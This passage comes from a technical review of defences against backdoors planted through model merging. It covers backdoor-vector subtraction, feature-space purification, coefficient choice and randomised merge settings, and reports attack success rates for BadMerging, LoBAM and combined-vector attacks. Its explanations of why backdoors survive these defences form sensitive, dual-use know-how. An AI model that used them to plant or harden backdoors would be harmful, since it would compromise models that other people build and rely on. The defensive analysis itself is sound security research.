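Adding a backdoor vector to a model plants a backdoor, so subtracting that vector should remove it. The merge creator doesn't have the attacker's vector, so the defence in *Backdoor Vectors* uses a substitute. The merge creator chooses a simple trigger, such as a white square, makes a backdoor vector for it using any dataset, and subtracts a multiple of that vector from the merged model. They don't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data.

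The method assumes that the unknown backdoor changes the weights in a direction similar to the substitute's, although the paper calls the method "assumption-free". The evidence for this similarity is that adding a vector with a fixed trigger made a *BadMerging* attack stronger, but adding a *BadMerging* vector did not make a fixed-trigger attack stronger.

The similarity also limits how much subtraction can achieve. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is $s$, then even the best multiple of the substitute leaves a fraction

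$$\sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

of the attacker's vector in place. The researchers measured similarities between the two types of attack of 0.50 on CIFAR100 and 0.67 on ImageNet100. The best possible subtraction would therefore leave about 87 and 75 percent of the vector's length. Success rates can fall further than that, because an attack fails once the target class no longer has the highest score.

In merges with nine clean models for the same task, a moderate subtraction lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR100 from 27.3 percent to between 16.6 and 20.7 percent, depending on the substitute trigger. On ImageNet100, the rate fell from 84.0 to about 66 percent. A stronger subtraction lowered the rates to 11.1 percent on CIFAR100 and 50.7 percent on ImageNet100, but also reduced accuracy by about 0.7 points.

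The defence did much worse against the researchers' own stronger attack, which combines several backdoor vectors into one. With four vectors combined, the stronger subtraction lowered the attack's success rate from 92.0 to 64.9 percent on CIFAR100 but only from 99.9 to 99.1 percent on ImageNet100. The reported results for five vectors under this defence are identical to those for four, which looks like a copying error. On the largest CLIP model, subtraction cut the combined attack's success rate from 32.2 to 1.1 percent on CIFAR100 and from 94.1 to 56.8 percent on ImageNet100. The benefit therefore varies greatly with the model and the task.

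All of these tests use image classifiers, merges for a single task, and either the *BadMerging* attack or its combined form. The researchers describe the method as a simple baseline rather than a final solution.

### Training an extra model against the backdoor

*From Parameters to Feature Space* takes the opposite approach and adds a model to the merge. The merge creator needs the weights of the merged model and the base model, and some labelled pictures, which don't have to come from the merged tasks. The paper uses 10,000 random pictures from ImageNet. The merge creator does not need to know which upload is malicious or what its trigger looks like.

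The first stage produces a stand-in for the trigger. The method divides the merged model's features into two perpendicular parts, one that matters for classifying pictures correctly and one that doesn't. It then learns a pattern that, when added to pictures, changes the second part as much as possible and the first as little as possible. A backdoor trigger should do something similar, since it changes the model's prediction without changing what the picture shows.

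The second stage trains an extra model to classify pictures correctly even when they contain this pattern or slightly altered, more harmful versions of it. During training, the method mixes the features of the extra model with those of the merged model and requires the mixtures to give the right answer too. This is the idea behind the blended training in *BadMerging*, used for defence. Finally, the merge creator combines the two models:

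$$\theta_{\text{purified}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{extra}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share given to the extra model.

The table shows results for merges of six tasks. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the average accuracy, both in percent. PAM, the strongest of the older defences in these tests, trains the model to be less sensitive to changes in its weights. In the last column, the attacker knows how the feature-space defence works and has trained the backdoor against it.

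| Defence | *BadMerging* attack | LoBAM attack | Attacker who knows the feature-space defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 / 63.6 | 86.1 / 58.4 | 99.96 / 62.7 |
| Subtraction | 64.2 / 42.9 | 8.6 / 38.8 | 80.1 / 44.0 |
| PAM | 4.4 / 46.7 | 3.1 / 52.2 | 18.1 / 49.1 |
| Feature-space method | 0.5 / 58.7 | 3.8 / 54.5 | 2.4 / 57.1 |

The last step shrinks the attacker's changes along with everything else in the merged model, so some of the effect could be dilution. But dilution alone would not stop the *BadMerging* attack, whose trigger exploits a weakness inherited from the base model, so the extra training must have repaired much of that weakness.

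Under the *BadMerging* attack, the loss averaged 5 points but varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on everyday pictures hardly changed, but it fell from 62.2 to 45.7 percent on satellite images and from 43.1 to 33.3 percent on traffic signs. ImageNet contains mostly everyday pictures, so the extra model probably learned little that helps with these two tasks. Using pictures closer to the merged tasks might reduce the loss, but a merge creator who downloads other people's models often doesn't have them.

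Subtraction lowers accuracy by about 20 points here, compared with less than one point in its inventors' tests. In a merge for a single task, nine clean models support the same skill and can compensate for the damage, but in a merge of six tasks each skill depends on one model. The two teams may also have subtracted at different strengths, and the second team had less reason to find the best one.

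Only its designers have tested the feature-space method, and only on image classifiers. It would need changes for language models, because they don't choose from a fixed list of classes and their triggers are words rather than image patterns.

### Smaller coefficients and more clean partners

A merge creator could give every unfamiliar model a low coefficient, but no study has tested this as a deliberate policy. It should protect better against language-model backdoors with arbitrary triggers than against attacks that exploit the base model. It hurts the merged model's performance most when no other model in the merge supplies the unfamiliar model's skill.

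When the coefficients must add up to one, lowering one model's share raises the others' combined share. *BadJudge* faced this problem when merging two models that both contained backdoors, and settled on equal shares. Equal shares also make sense for a merge creator who suspects that one of several models is malicious but can't tell which. With $n$ models, at least one must have a share of $1/n$ or more, so equal shares keep the largest share as small as possible.

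Some direct evidence supports adding clean models for the same task. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, that *Backdoor Vectors* reports for merges with five clean partners and a coefficient of 0.2, and with nine clean partners and a coefficient of 0.1.

| Attack | Dataset | Five clean partners | Nine clean partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadMerging* | CIFAR100 | 34.9 | 27.3 |
| *BadMerging* | ImageNet100 | 97.0 | 84.0 |
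| Several BadNets vectors combined | CIFAR100 | 100 | 12.2 |
| Several BadNets vectors combined | ImageNet100 | 100 | 29.5 |
| Several *BadMerging* vectors combined | CIFAR100 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Several *BadMerging* vectors combined | ImageNet100 | 100 | 99.99 |

The experiment changed the number of partners and the coefficient together, so it doesn't separate their effects, but it does show that the benefit depends on the attack. Merging ten models instead of six largely defeated the combined BadNets attack, which uses an arbitrary trigger, but hardly affected the combined attack that exploits weaknesses in the base model. Clean merges of ten models were also slightly more accurate than clean merges of six.

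Suitable partners are hard to find, because some models from other strangers may also be malicious, and a merge creator who has trained their own partners already has the skill they wanted from the upload. The merge creator could instead train one modest model for the task and merge it with the stronger upload. Even a modest model might repair part of the inherited weakness, but its effect on an attack prepared for such partners is unknown.

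### Randomness and secrecy

Merge creators could also choose their settings at random, so that no attacker can predict them. None of these studies tests that as a defence, but an example shows when it would help. Suppose there are two settings, A and B. An upload prepared for A works on 90 percent of inputs containing the trigger if the merge creator uses A, and on 10 percent if the merge creator uses B. An upload prepared for B does the reverse. An attacker who knows the merge creator will use A can therefore succeed on 90 percent of these inputs, but if the merge creator decides by coin toss, either upload succeeds on an average of 50 percent.

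Suppose the attacker can also build an upload that works on 80 percent of inputs under both settings. The coin toss then lowers the success rate only from 90 to 80 percent. *BadMerging* and *RogueMerge* train their attacks for a range of merges, so those attacks resemble this third upload. To stop them, the merge creator needs a setting under which they fail, such as a very strict limit on task vectors. If such a setting exists and its drawbacks are acceptable, the merge creator should use it every time, because using it for a random half of merges would leave the other half exposed.

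Random settings may also produce a worse model, as copied settings did in the Japanese mathematics merge by Akiba and colleagues. A merge creator could limit the drop in quality by testing many settings and choosing at random among the best, but the best settings may be similar enough for one backdoor to work under all of them.

Whatever protection unpredictability offers, the merge creator needs the recipe to be unpredictable only until the attacker uploads the model. The creator can then publish the full recipe without helping the attacker with that model. But if the creator reuses the recipe, the next attacker can prepare for it.

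Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. By this standard, an unusual but fixed coefficient is a poor defence, because it stops working once attackers learn of it. The feature-space method has better evidence, since its designers tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked, but they designed that attack themselves and another team might find a stronger one. *RogueMerge* did not test clipping or distillation this way, so its results show how they perform against an attacker who didn't expect them.

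A merge creator can also choose the models at random. Suppose six uploads offer the same skill at similar quality and one is malicious. If the merge creator always takes the top-ranked upload, the attacker can aim for the top rank, but a random pick includes the malicious model only one time in six. Even an attacker who knows the pick is random cannot improve those odds by making the backdoor more robust. Merging all six would include the malicious model every time, and in the corresponding ImageNet100 test, the *BadMerging* attack succeeded on 97 percent of pictures with the trigger. The attacker's best response to random selection is to upload more models under different names, so this defense works only if the merge creator can tell whether the candidates come from different people.
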